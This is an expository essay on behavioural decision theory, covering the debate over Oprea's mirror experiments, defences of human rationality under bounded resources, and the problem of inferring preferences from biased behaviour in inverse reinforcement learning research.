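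Simonsohn gives two reasons why confused people would produce the fourfold pattern with mirrors. Some probably thought the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers tend towards the middle of the list. A random amount between zero and $25 averages $12.50, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, disputes that his participants were still confused when they began. He had designed the questions to teach people the payment rules, and this seems to have worked. The share of participants who got the mirror rule wrong fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only 10% gave answers consistent with a lottery on all three mirror questions that could reveal whether they were confusing mirrors with lotteries.

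He also points out that people who made more mistakes in the questions showed larger anomalies with lotteries as well as with mirrors. Making little effort would explain that, but mistaking mirrors for lotteries would not. This is a good reply to Simonsohn's first reason but a weaker one to his second, because people who make little effort may well answer carelessly.

### Means and medians

Oprea's other main reply is that the result of the reanalysis depends on using medians. Among participants who made no mistakes in the questions, the *average* valuation of every mirror he analysed differed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of all deviations went that way, for both mirrors and lotteries. He considers the median a poor summary because a small change in the data would have moved it.

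However, averages cannot show whether everyone makes the same error or only some people answer at random. In a group where 70% of people value everything correctly and 30% name random amounts between zero and $25, the average valuation is 0.7 × $2.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $5.50 for a 10% chance of $25, and $19.50 for a 90% chance. The person who moves every answer 30% of the way towards $12.50 gives exactly the same prices. But the group's median valuations are $2.50 and $22.50, because most of its members value both gambles correctly.

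Careless answering could also explain the direction of the deviations. For chances of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%, an average of about 82% of random answers would deviate in the direction of prospect theory, which is more than the three quarters that Oprea reports. But the median participant in the full sample made the usual errors with mirrors, so a small careless minority cannot fully explain his original result.

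Oprea says that his conclusion about lotteries depends mainly on the correlation between people's errors in the lottery and mirror versions. That correlation was about as strong among those who made no mistakes in the questions, and the first version of the comment did not address it. In July 2025, Wu announced a revision that did (*Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, 2025). According to the revision, noisy answers create the correlation. This is plausible because someone who answers carelessly about mirrors will probably answer carelessly about lotteries too.

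### The dispute in 2026

Part of the disagreement is about words. When a person finds a valuation too much trouble and picks something near the middle of the list, Oprea calls it a response to complexity and Simonsohn calls it measurement error. They agree that such answers can look like probability weighting, and that past experimenters paid too little attention to this. Oprea sees his results as evidence about what prospect theory describes, and denies that he wants to replace the theory with "complexity".

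They still disagree about how far the mirror results apply to earlier experiments. Simonsohn argues that Oprea's tasks were far more confusing than the usual ones and so cannot show how many mistakes people normally make. The difference in the rates of incoherent answers, 21% against 3%, supports him. Oprea's data show that effort and attention affect lottery valuations a good deal, but they do not justify treating most of the fourfold pattern in earlier work as error.

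Direct choices between two options could provide a better test, because careless answers push the share of people choosing each option towards 50% instead of creating the fourfold pattern. So far the results conflict. Oprea cites a 2023 study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices with mirrors and lotteries. Simonsohn describes a newer experiment by George Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but treated the two alike with mirrors. Only about half of Wu's participants chose a 10% chance over its expected value in cash, so the lottery results don't clearly support prospect theory either.

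Researchers also still disagree about how to recognise a mistake. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* responds to the treatment of cognitive uncertainty in Bernheim and colleagues' (2026) study of small-stakes caution and the common-ratio effect. A person's doubt about her answer is useful evidence that it might be wrong, but people can also doubt good decisions and be confident in bad ones.

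## Whether people who decide well within their limits are rational

Nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention. If people make good use of what they have, it seems harsh to call them irrational because their choices break an axiom. The full argument goes something like this:

1. A standard of rationality applies to a mind only as far as that mind can meet it.
2. Full compliance with the axioms of expected utility theory takes more computing than any human being can do.
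3. The methods people use to make decisions are the best they can run, or nearly the best.
4. So people are not irrational when these methods lead them to violate the axioms.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A person's limits excuse her for violating an axiom only if she could not have done better, within the same limits, by deciding differently. Premise 2 matters less than it seems to, because even when a person can comply with an axiom, doing so may not be worth the effort.

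### Judging a choice and judging a person

Someone given ten seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head will almost certainly get the wrong answer. Nobody should blame her, but her answer is still wrong. In the same way, a set of choices can violate transitivity even if the person could not have avoided it.

Premise 1 is plausible as a limit on what we can demand of people, but not as a limit on what counts as a good choice. The argument may show that people who violate the axioms do not deserve criticism, but it does not show that the violations are harmless or that a calculator or adviser could not help. For example, a chess player can learn a lot from a computer whose play she will never match.

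The premise also needs an account of which limits count. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, point out that the brain's structure limits everything it does. If every feature of the brain counts as a limit, nobody could have done better, and the claim that people do their best is trivially true.

Davis and Marcus also mention the method of loci, in which people remember a list by imagining its items along a familiar route. With practice, it lets ordinary people remember far more than they normally would. Someone who has never learned it may be making the best use of her untrained memory, but not of the memory she could have with practice. Anyone who defends her as rational within her limits has to specify which of these two memories to judge her by.

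### Competence and slips

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended human rationality without relying on limited computing power. *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 1981) uses a distinction from linguistics between competence, a person's underlying grasp of the rules, and performance, what she does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who knows the language well may still lose track of a long sentence and produce bad grammar.

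Linguists work out the rules of English from the judgements of native speakers, so those speakers cannot all be wrong about the grammar. Cohen thought standards of reasoning come from people's intuitions in a similar way. Philosophers test a proposed rule against people's intuitions about particular cases, and adjust the rule until the two fit. Psychologists who want to describe people's competence have to start from the same intuitions, so they should arrive at the same rules. On this view, an experiment can reveal slips, a lack of education or experimenter error, but never an irrational competence.

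*Reason and Rationality* describes the opposite interpretation, that ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and have to rely on simple rules that lead to mistakes.

The philosopher Edward Stein replied to Cohen in *Without Good Reason* (1996), arguing that standards of reasoning should be tested against philosophical arguments and scientific findings as well as ordinary intuitions. For example, many people feel that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads, and they would be wrong even if they still felt this after thinking about it. The rules that pass this wider test may not match the rules people have in their heads, so it takes experiments to find out how good human competence is.

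Cohen's defence has particular trouble with bid-choice reversals. Slips do not explain them well, because people mostly reverse in one direction and often do so again when they repeat the task. It is also hard for Cohen to say that the axioms are the wrong standard, because many people endorse them when they see them as general rules, and some then change their choices to fit. Their intuitions about the rules conflict with their intuitions about the bets, so they have no single set of intuitions that both the standard and their competence could match.

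### What no brain can compute

Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no computer could handle the large cases. A hiker might have 30 things she would like to bring and a limit on the weight she can carry. There are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion, and each further item doubles the number. Computer scientists have clever methods for this *knapsack problem*, but they know of none that is fast on every large case, and most doubt that one exists.

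A shopper with a fixed budget faces the same problem, with prices instead of weights. Peter Bossaerts and Carsten Murawski argued in 2017 that theories of choice ignore this kind of difficulty. Lieder and Griffiths cite them for the claim that real-world decisions are far too complex for people to solve exactly. In an experiment Bossaerts and Murawski published in 2016, people did worse on the knapsack problems that are harder for computers. Only a minority found the best solution, and those who did seemed not to realise it.

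Beliefs cause similar trouble. In another commentary, Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues consider a game in which every player has three possible moves. A person needs nine numbers to give each combination of moves a probability if there are two players, and about 3.5 billion if there are 20.

Settling for a rough answer does not always help. Lieder and Griffiths also cite the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, who argued in 2008 that many of the problems people supposedly solve are intractable. In 2011, van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham showed that even approximating ideal reasoning about probabilities is intractable unless the problems have special structure.

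These results make premise 2 very plausible for a person's life as a whole, but not for two simple bets. Comparing the average payoffs of two bets with two outcomes each takes four multiplications, two additions and a comparison. Consistency takes even less work, since a person only has to check that she put the higher price on the bet she chose. A computer could check all the pairs among 100 bets by making 4,950 comparisons.

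Someone could also satisfy the axioms very easily by pricing every bet at its average payoff and always choosing the bet with the higher price. She would never contradict herself, but her choices might not reflect how she feels about risk. It is hard to be consistent in a way that also gives her what she wants.

### A student defends his reversal

Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview in which Sarah Lichtenstein questions a male college student about these bets:

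- Bet A: an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise a loss of 150 (the $-bet)
- Bet B: a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points, otherwise a loss of 100 (the P-bet)

The two bets have almost the same expected value, at about 385 and 386 points. The student had chosen Bet B all three times, but each time he had priced Bet A higher, at 500, 650 and finally 550 points, against 400 for Bet B.

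Lichtenstein asks whether the mismatch bothers him, and he says not really. He would take Bet B every time because he would probably lose Bet A, but he could not price Bet B any higher because its prize is only 400 points. He admits that the pattern shows "my reasoning process isn't so good", but has no qualms about it. When she asks him to make the pattern reasonable, he replies that it already is.

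She then takes him through a money pump. He pays her 550 points for Bet A, swaps it for Bet B because he would rather play that, and sells Bet B back to her for 401. He is now 149 points worse off. He says he noticed this immediately, and he sees that she could keep repeating the trades.

He now thinks he might change something, though he would need more time. Lichtenstein tells him he could remove the conflict by cutting his price for Bet A to 399 or less. He objects that he would be doing this "just to make myself look rational", since he would not really sell the bet for 399. He might change his choice instead, but he would not be happier playing Bet A. Lichtenstein gives up, saying she has pushed him as far as she can without insulting him.

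A lack of computing power does not explain this very well. The student followed every step of the pump, and Lichtenstein told him which price would solve the problem. He had justified his 550 points as roughly a third of the prize, which leaves out the likely loss of 150. With a pencil, he could have worked out that the average gain from the 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 is about 489 points and the average loss is about 104. The difference is 385, which is below his price for Bet B.

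But he may not have wanted to price the bet at its average payoff. He seems to have had no single view of what Bet A was worth to him, and more arithmetic would not necessarily have given him one. A defender could also say that he had little reason to work out its worth because the trades were imaginary. That is a fair excuse for his original answers, but a weaker one for those he gave at the end of a half-hour interview about two bets.

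One student's case does not show how common this is, and most of the people Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed after their third experiment eventually changed an answer.

### Fitting the costs to the behaviour

Premise 3 is hard to test because researchers can choose so freely which limits and costs to assume. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev makes this objection in his commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. He points out that someone who makes too little use of probabilities might have a distorted impression of them and use it well, or have an accurate impression and use it poorly.

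Suppose someone prices a 90% chance of $25 at $19.50. We can't tell from the price whether they perceived the chance as 78% and multiplied correctly, or perceived it as 90% and multiplied badly.

Adam Sanborn and colleagues give a real example in another commentary. People make systematic errors when they judge how likely it is that two things are both true. One theory is that they average the two probabilities, because averaging works well despite noise. Another is that they represent probabilities in a compact form, described by the mathematics of quantum theory, to save mental space. A third is that they imagine only a few cases, to save time. Each theory explains the errors as a good use of limited resources, but the limits differ, and they probably cannot all be the right explanation.

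A perceptual illusion illustrates the same problem. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment with three boxes, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. People who lifted the heavy box alone and then all three together said the heavy box alone felt heavier. Mandelbaum and colleagues doubt that any rational inference could lead to this conclusion, since a group of objects cannot weigh less than one of its members.

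In their reply to the commentaries, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) suggest that people estimate volume and density separately, adjust each estimate towards what is typical, and multiply the results. In a simplified version, the heavy box has a volume of 1 and a density of 250, and the stack has a volume of 3 and a density of about 103.

- If people move only the volumes halfway towards their midpoint of 2, they estimate 1.5 × 250 = 375 grams for the box and 2.5 × 103 = 258 for the stack. The box feels heavier.
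- If they also move the densities halfway towards their midpoint of about 177, they estimate 320 grams for the box and 350 for the stack. The illusion disappears.

The explanation therefore works only if people adjust volume and density by suitable amounts. Lieder and Griffiths call their assumptions reasonable but offer no separate measurement of them.

Christopher Bates and colleagues propose using a single measure of mental capacity from information theory for every task, so that researchers could not invent a new limit to explain each result. Lieder and Griffiths like the idea for memory and perception, but think a shortage of time is a different kind of limit from a shortage of memory.

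They have a better answer to the general charge. They agree that adjusting the assumed limits to fit the data is a "double-edged sword". They say researchers should ideally measure the limits separately, and otherwise judge a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain.

People can also fall short when compared with a specific ideal. In one line of research on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time, and agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time. The 86% would mean more if we knew how well a crude strategy would have done. In simple perceptual tasks that rewarded both speed and accuracy, people were too slow because they gathered too much information before deciding.

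So the claim that people use the best available method has content, but it is sometimes false. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may be far from rational in some situations. They describe their assumption that people use their resources well as a way of generating hypotheses about how the mind works, and say they never set out to prove people rational. They also agree with Rahnev that their method could succeed even if the assumption is false. This is a sensible way to do psychology, but premise 3 depends on the assumption being at least nearly true.

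### Who finds the best method?

If a person needs a method to choose how she decides, she needs another method to choose that one, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this regress by proposing that people mostly get their methods from evolution, development and learning, and so rarely have to work out which is best.

They add that working out the ideal amount of time to think would be even harder than making an ideal decision. Even a resource-rational person will therefore sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink.

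This answers the regress, but it makes premise 3 a claim about history, that evolution had enough time and pressure to produce good methods or that people had enough relevant experience to learn them. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that these conditions may fail when people are adapting to a new environment, or in rare situations with no serious consequences. They add that if many methods do almost equally well, people need not end up with the best one. Naming a selling price for a bet in a laboratory is new to most people, and small errors cost them very little. The defence is therefore weak for the experiments that produced the clearest reversals.

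The environment the methods suit also matters. Davis and Marcus note that people forget passport numbers and where they parked, and that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Lieder and Griffiths reply that human memory may be well adapted to the problems our ancestors faced. This might explain the failures, but methods that suited our ancestors may still work badly for people today.

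Davis and Marcus also mention drunk drivers and people who have died while taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a good method only has to do well on average, across all the situations a person might face, so a few terrible decisions do not refute their view. That is correct, but it also means that a few good decisions do not support their view, and nobody has measured the average across a whole life.

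The reversals that survived Grether and Plott's real payments are another difficulty. A defender can fairly reply that those payments hardly punished small errors.

Another reply is that people were following a habit and could not learn a better method in an hour. Lieder and Griffiths argue that habits are often worth having because they save so much thought. But premise 3 requires that the habit of overpricing long shots be worth having somewhere in people's lives. Without evidence that it is, calling the overpricing a habit does not justify it.

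### Test scores and errors

Differences between people can help us compare some of these explanations. If errors are random slips, someone who makes one on one task should be no more likely than anyone else to make one on another. If errors come from limited computing power, people with more of it should make fewer.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, compared students' answers on reasoning tasks with their scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test. The students with higher scores more often gave the textbook answer:

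| Task | Correlation with SAT score | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows logically | 0.47 | 22% |
| Choosing which evidence would test a rule | 0.39 | 16% |
| Judging the quality of arguments | 0.36 | 13% |
| Reasoning about statistics | 0.35 | 12% |

Students who did well on one task also tended to do well on the others. In another study, 121 students judged that two things were more likely to be true together than one of them was to be true at all, which can't be right. The 29 students who avoided this mistake scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT than the rest.

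The links between tasks are hard to explain if people only make random slips, so they count against that part of Cohen's defence. The links with SAT scores also make it less likely that the textbook answers are wrong, though the higher-scoring students may have seen more of the textbook material.

The evidence for the bounded-rationality defence is mixed. Ability seems to matter, as the defence predicts, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Stanovich and West also found that students who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views did better than their SAT scores predicted. Some of the less willing students may have had enough ability to answer correctly but not used it, and limited computing power would not excuse their mistakes.

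The pattern did not hold for some problems that required students to combine evidence about a particular case with how common something is in general. Students who gave the textbook answer to these problems did not have higher SAT scores. Stanovich and West thought that researchers might be applying the wrong standard here, or that the students might have understood the question differently.

These were reasoning problems, so they cannot show whether more able people make fewer bid-choice reversals. The student in Lichtenstein's interview seems to have been able enough to see his inconsistency, but he still did not want to correct it.

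### Facts and the word "rational"

Two people could agree on everything that happened in that interview and still disagree about whether the student was irrational. If the word means that his answers do not fit one ranking, he was. If it means that his way of deciding generally serves him badly, half an hour of talk about imaginary points cannot show whether he was. If it means that he ignored a conflict he understood, the charge is more serious, though he did ask for more time.

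The philosopher Matteo Colombo warns in his commentary on Lieder and Griffiths that ambiguous words have often hidden agreement about the evidence in arguments about rationality. In reply, Lieder and Griffiths recommend that researchers say which kind of rationality they are assessing, and what they assume about the person's goals, limits and environment. Going further, Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, want researchers in their field to stop concentrating on whether behaviour is optimal and to build detailed models that explain it across many tasks.

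Some of the disagreement is over questions that experiments could answer, and it would remain even if everyone defined their terms. Researchers do not yet know how far steep penalties would reduce overpricing, or how close people come to the best method when someone measures their limits in advance. They also need better evidence on how many people stand by a reversal once they fully understand it.

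Colombo also asks the normative question of why anyone ought to be resource-rational. Arguments for expected utility theory, such as money pumps, do not obviously support a standard that allows people to violate that theory. Lieder and Griffiths answer that expected utility justifies their standard, because the best mind is the one that produces the most expected utility within its limits.

That answer creates a problem for the defence, because limited minds still need expected utility theory to determine which of their methods are good. To say whether the student's price of 550 points was a worthwhile shortcut, we would have to know what Bet A was worth to him, and his choices and prices imply different values.

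The same problem affects practical advice. Lieder and Griffiths would teach people simple rules that suit limited minds, instead of teaching them the axioms and hoping they comply. An experiment could compare the two kinds of training by how much money people win afterwards. But if people also care about risk, as the student did when he chose the bet he was almost sure to win, the experimenter would need a way to find out how much they care about it.

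## Separating what people value from the errors they make

We can call a choice a mistake only if we know what the person wanted, but we mostly learn what people want from what they choose. Computer scientists face this circularity when they try to build machines that act on someone's behalf. Nobody can write down everything a person cares about, so many researchers would like a machine to infer it from the person's behaviour.

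### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain given behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions that an artificial agent could use.

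A machine that has learned how a driver trades speed against safety can plan for a road she has never taken, and perhaps drive better than she does. Copying her directly would be simpler, but the machine would have no example to follow on that road.

Separating what a person values from the errors they make requires some model of how they decide. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a losing move. An observer who assumes she always picks the best move for her purposes has to conclude that she wanted to lose, while one who knows that people often play chess badly will conclude that she wanted to win and overlooked something.

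Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give a more everyday case. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, as most of us would say, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Random mistakes fit both explanations equally well.

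### Fitting the Boltzmann model to the two bets

The usual way to allow for mistakes is the Boltzmann choice model from the discussion of Allais's problem. With any number of options, a person chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / [exp(β U(a)) + exp(β U(b)) + …]

where the sum covers every available option and β sets how reliably she picks the best one. When a choice affects what happens later, U(a) includes the rewards she can expect afterwards. For two options A and B, rearranging the formula gives

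β[U(A) − U(B)] = log[P(A)/P(B)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. An observer who knows how often someone chooses A can therefore work out how much better A is for her, in units that depend on β.

In the 1990 experiment by Tversky and colleagues, people chose the P-bet 74% of the time but priced it higher only 34% of the time. Suppose an observer treats the group as one person and takes each answer as a noisy report of the same preference:

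| Evidence | Share favouring the P-bet | Utility gap in favour of the P-bet, times β |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 74% | +1.05 |
| Prices | 34% | −0.66 |
| Both, with equal weight | 54% | +0.16 |

From the pooled answers, he will conclude that this person is nearly indifferent between the bets, although she clearly favours one when choosing and the other when pricing. His conclusion also depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten answers were prices, the pooled share would be 38% and he would conclude that she prefers the $-bet. If nine in ten were choices, it would be 70% and he would conclude that she prefers the other bet. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would make him more confident in his conclusion but would not change it.

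He could let β differ between the two tasks, in case people are more careless in one of them. But β cannot be negative, so carelessness cannot reverse a preference. With equal numbers of choices and prices, the best he can do is rank the P-bet higher and set β to zero for pricing. The model then predicts that prices are equally likely to favour either bet, when in fact two thirds of them favour the $-bet.

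With a bias added, the model matches both percentages exactly if the P-bet is better by 1.05 and pricing shifts the comparison by 1.71 towards the $-bet, which would mean that people overprice long shots. But it matches them equally well if the $-bet is better by 0.66 and direct choice shifts the comparison by 1.71 towards the P-bet, which would mean that people choose too cautiously. The experiments with sure sums showed that the prices are inconsistent with people's other choices, but this is a reason to suspect the prices only if we already trust the choices.

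### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her skills and biases. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so he cannot learn more by watching her for longer.

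Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

The student whom Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed chose the P-bet every time and priced the $-bet higher every time. Here are some of the accounts that fit him:

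| What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| Money, with a strong liking for safe bets | Chooses well but overprices long shots |
| Money, with little concern for safety | Prices well but chooses too cautiously |
| As little money as possible | Acts as if he wanted money, and overprices long shots |
| To give exactly these answers | Perfectly |
| Nothing | Gives these answers by reflex |

All five predict the same answers, but a machine built to help him would need to know which is true. If it acted on the third, it would give his money away. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show how badly this could go. Whatever the machine does, it will fall short by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits everything it has observed.

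### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists are used to having many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The last three rows of the table look contrived, so one might hope that a preference for simple accounts would remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reason as follows:

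1. An account that fits a person's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The reflex account needs only that program and a few extra lines stating that she wants nothing. The account on which she wants to do exactly what she does is about as short.
3. These useless accounts are therefore among the simplest that fit.
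4. To reverse any account, put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

The fourth step implies that preferring simpler explanations does not let us determine whether the chess player wants to win, or wants to lose but chooses moves as if she wanted to win.

The argument does depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account was one character long and every other account was enormously long, but they would already have to know the true account. The four steps are valid in any language that can express a minus sign or a simple search briefly.

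Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true account is more complicated than the useless ones, because it has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, for instance, people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and an account of their values would have to specify by how much and why. Their argument is plausible, but someone might still find a short theory of human error. Even then, the problem of the reversed account would remain.

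We work out what other people want every day, and we often agree about what a given person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as deciding sensibly. We cannot get these from observation alone, much as David Hume argued that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts alone. People's assumptions differ somewhat between cultures, and a person's judgement of her own values can depend on the order in which she is asked about them.

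Resource rationality looks like a promising source of such assumptions. If people use nearly the best methods their brains can run, an observer could work out those methods and reason backwards from behaviour to values. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might work in theory, but think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. This objection is fair against accounts that explain our biases as adaptations to ancestral life, but it is weaker if people acquired their methods by learning to get what they themselves want.

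### Adding assumptions and evidence

Fairly modest assumptions are enough to rule out the reversed account. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that she is either reasonably good at getting what she wants or has done some tasks where we know what she wants.

Oprea's boxes show how tasks with a known right answer might help separate values from errors. A participant who values a sure $22.50 at $19 has made an error of $3.50, as long as she prefers more money to less. If she also values a 90% chance of $25 at $19, and we assume that she makes the same error with lotteries, the chance is really worth $22.50 to her. But Oprea and his critics disagree about whether people make the same errors in the two tasks, and for the same reasons.

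Other kinds of evidence can also help, but using them requires further assumptions. If a person says that she prefers the P-bet, her statement is one more piece of behaviour, and we have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. The statement is still useful alongside her direct choices and her choices between each bet and a sure sum. All three may contain errors, but if the errors have different causes, they are unlikely to favour the same bet every time.

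Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and must call or fold. If she wants money and goes by the cards, she will call because Bob probably has a weaker hand. If she instead wants Bob to win, to flatter him, and goes by his confident manner, she will think he has the better hand and will also call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent winning and losing, which is also a hard problem.

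### Uncertain decisions

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that people's preferences can be easier to infer when they are uncertain about what they are choosing than when they know exactly.

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who is not having one carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a patient who is having one carries a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c for treating and q(1 − c) for not treating. Treating has the lower expected loss when q is greater than c.

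Suppose she treats patients whose chance of a heart attack is 25% but not those whose chance is 15%. Then c is between 0.15 and 0.25, so she considers a missed heart attack between three and six times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If doctors always knew whether a patient was having a heart attack, all competent doctors would make the same decisions, and nobody could learn anything about c from them.

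Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions an observer must see to estimate c. Estimating c twice as precisely takes about twice as many decisions. The observer also needs more decisions if few patients are near the doctor's threshold.

They also allow for some kinds of imperfect doctor, such as one who ignores some of the test results but makes the best use of the rest. If the observer knows which results she ignores, he can still learn c as precisely as he likes. If he does not know, he can do this as long as the rules she might be using meet an extra condition. This is encouraging because it shows that people's choices can reveal what they value even when they decide badly.

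But it covers only some kinds of mistakes. Suppose the doctor overestimates small risks and judges a 20% chance to be 30%. If c is 0.3, she will start treating patients when the true chance reaches 20%. An observer who thinks she judges risks correctly will conclude that c is 0.2, mistaking her error about probability for a greater fear of missing a heart attack. The same ambiguity arises whenever someone takes a long shot, since she may value the prize highly or overweight the chance of winning it.

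### Early attempts to model the errors

If we know what kind of mistake a person makes, we can build it into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are a month further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers the $110.

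In their example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, she takes a longer route that avoids passing the doughnut shop. The Boltzmann model would imply that she prefers doughnuts and went to the café by mistake. The model with temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% said that she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is not clear evidence that most people would agree with the model.

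Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted values as her preferences, so they favour what she wants when she plans the route over what she wants when she smells the doughnuts. Most of us would do the same, especially for their other example, a daily smoker who wants to quit. But this is a judgement about which of her wishes should count, and her trips provide no more evidence for it than for the alternative.

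Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much it matters to model people's errors correctly. They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check what an observer infers about it. Each simulated person had one bias, such as shortsightedness or optimism. An observer who wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model often did worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his original guess, because he became confident of something false. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one who assumed the Boltzmann model.

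They also found that a biased person's values can be easier to infer than a rational person's. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same if she cared little about speed, but otherwise left the road to overtake. With four possible reward functions, an observer who knew that the driver planned three steps ahead raised the probability of the true one from 25% to about 50%. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, he learned almost nothing. Of the biases they tried in small random problems, only loss aversion never made a person's values easier to infer.

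Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids that contained rewards, and trained a neural network to imitate how they planned. The table shows how much reward a machine could collect by using what it had inferred, as a share of the maximum:

| Approach | Average share of the maximum reward |
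|---|---|
| Assume that people always act optimally | 67.0% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Start from optimal planning, then learn the planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner helped only when it started from an assumption. For people who planned perfectly, the neural network with known rewards recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact method. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the networks of 2019.

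### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of human decisions is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identified assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and checked this with simulated and human data. Under those assumptions, better models of people should make the inferred rewards more accurate.

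The kind of error matters as well as its size. Suppose an observer assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1. In a simple choice, every utility gap he infers will be half its true size, but he will still rank the options correctly. Overpricing is worse because it raises the apparent value of the $-bet much more than that of the P-bet, which changes their order. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) set out to describe exactly which errors each standard model tolerates. They point out that these models are known to be wrong in most applications, and that few researchers had studied the consequences.

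More recent work has mostly modelled particular limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with drivers who fail to notice things. In one test, a simulated driver faces cones, parked cars and patches of ice. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning model, which assumes the driver notices everything but may get a bonus for driving over ice. They acknowledge that some sensible reward function may always capture the behaviour well enough. But if the driver simply did not see the ice, a car designed to seek that bonus would steer towards it.

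*More Than Irrational* (2025) does something similar for memory. It explains a person's odd choices by what she has probably forgotten, which it estimates from her actions as she takes them. The method assumes that both she and the observer know how the world works, and its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic cases.

An apparent error may also come from a gap in the record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers doctors who respond to something that isn't recorded in the patient's file. The method finds the smallest changes to the recorded information that would make the doctor's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation, and inferring strange values or a bias would be unwise. The method cannot show that the doctor actually had the missing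 information.

### People who are still learning what they like

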